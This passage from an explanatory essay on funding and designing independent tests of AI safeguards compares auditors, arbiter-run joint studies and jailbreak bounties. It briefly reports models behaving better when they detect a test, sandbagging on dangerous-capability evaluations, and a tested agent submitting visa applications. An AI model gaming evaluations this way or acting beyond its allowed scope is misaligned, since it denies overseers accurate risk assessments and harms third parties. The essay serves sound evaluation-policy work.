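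The money for an evaluation could come from insurers, who lose if an auditor underestimates a risk, or from a levy on the whole industry. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that developers would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the first members. A shared fund makes testers less dependent on any one company. But the Forum belongs to the developers, so the fund would need managers the companies can't replace. Otherwise, the industry as a whole could still favor lenient testers. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

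Refusing payment, as METR does, doesn't make testers fully independent, because they can't do much of their work unless the companies give them access. A legal right of access would help more than a new source of funding.

### Three models

Suppose a company says its filters stop people from using a model to get instructions for making biological weapons. A fully separate auditor would test the model with and without the filters, read the company's records and write its own report. In a joint study, attackers and the filters' designers would plan the test together under a neutral arbiter. In an open bounty, anyone could earn money by getting past the filters.

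| Model | What it does well | What it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Separate auditor | Sees confidential evidence and can judge the whole company | Depends on access and may misunderstand the system; a small team has a limited range of ideas |
| Joint study with an arbiter | Settles in advance what the filters should do and what counts as failure | Takes long to arrange; the two sides may agree on an easy test |
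| Open bounty | Brings in many people with different ideas, who prove their point with a working attack | Participants usually see only the model's answers; a lack of winners is hard to interpret |

Of the three, only the auditor can find problems outside the system the company presents. Brundage and colleagues mention companies that keep several versions of a model, including internal ones with fewer restrictions. A favorable report on the public version may be correct and still give the wrong impression of the company.

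The rules that Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman drew up in psychology would need little change for a joint study. The arbiter, perhaps a biologist whom neither side employs, would keep the questions secret and grade the answers. Such a study takes a lot of effort, so it makes most sense when the two sides already disagree about what a safeguard achieves.

Bounties are best for claims that a single example can refute. But if nobody wins the prize, the safeguard may be strong, the prize may be too small, or the best attackers may have been busy elsewhere. Organizers should at least record how many people took part and for how long. They can also give the successful attacks to an auditor, who can find out why they worked and look for similar weaknesses in other versions.

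### Where the history is a poor guide

Many safety claims have no clear test of success, unlike the image defenses, which were unusually easy to judge. Testers can agree on a list of forbidden questions and a grading scheme beforehand, but the developer may then make the model safe only for questions like those.

Rando and colleagues think an attack on a vaguely defined safeguard is still worth demonstrating when the possible harm is clear and immediate. To advance scientific understanding, they prefer that researchers study smaller, exactly defined problems. They also report a more hopeful view that stopping one kind of behavior in every situation may be simpler than classifying every image correctly.

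Unlike image classifiers, language models may behave better when they detect signs of a test, as in OpenAI and Apollo Research's study. Brundage and colleagues list a related problem, called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities to avoid triggering restrictions. Either behavior undermines the calculation with 300 attempts, and more attempts don't help, because the model may act differently after the test. Testers have to make the test harder to recognize or look for signs of the behavior inside the model, which is another reason to give them white-box access.

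Carlini and his colleagues could publish every detail of an attack on a digit classifier without endangering anyone. Publishing a method for getting weapons instructions out of a model could endanger people, and in biology even the test questions and answers may be too dangerous to release. Canada's AI safety institute, whose position UK AISI also summarizes, wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their aims and methods but to withhold dangerous details. Withholding them is a considerable loss for science, because outsiders found most of the errors in earlier work by rerunning published code. A second qualified team could repeat the test in a secure setting, but far fewer people would be checking the work.

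Some evidence, such as images of child sexual abuse, is illegal to possess. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems and found only one with instructions for what to do if a model produced such images.

Tests of AI agents can cause real damage, as in the break-ins of 2026, unlike laboratory tests of whether a model misreads photographs. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. Testers who use models without safeguards therefore need secure computers, someone watching the model and a way to stop it quickly. Cutting the model off from the internet is safer still, but it makes the test less realistic and may make it easier for the model to recognize that it is being tested.
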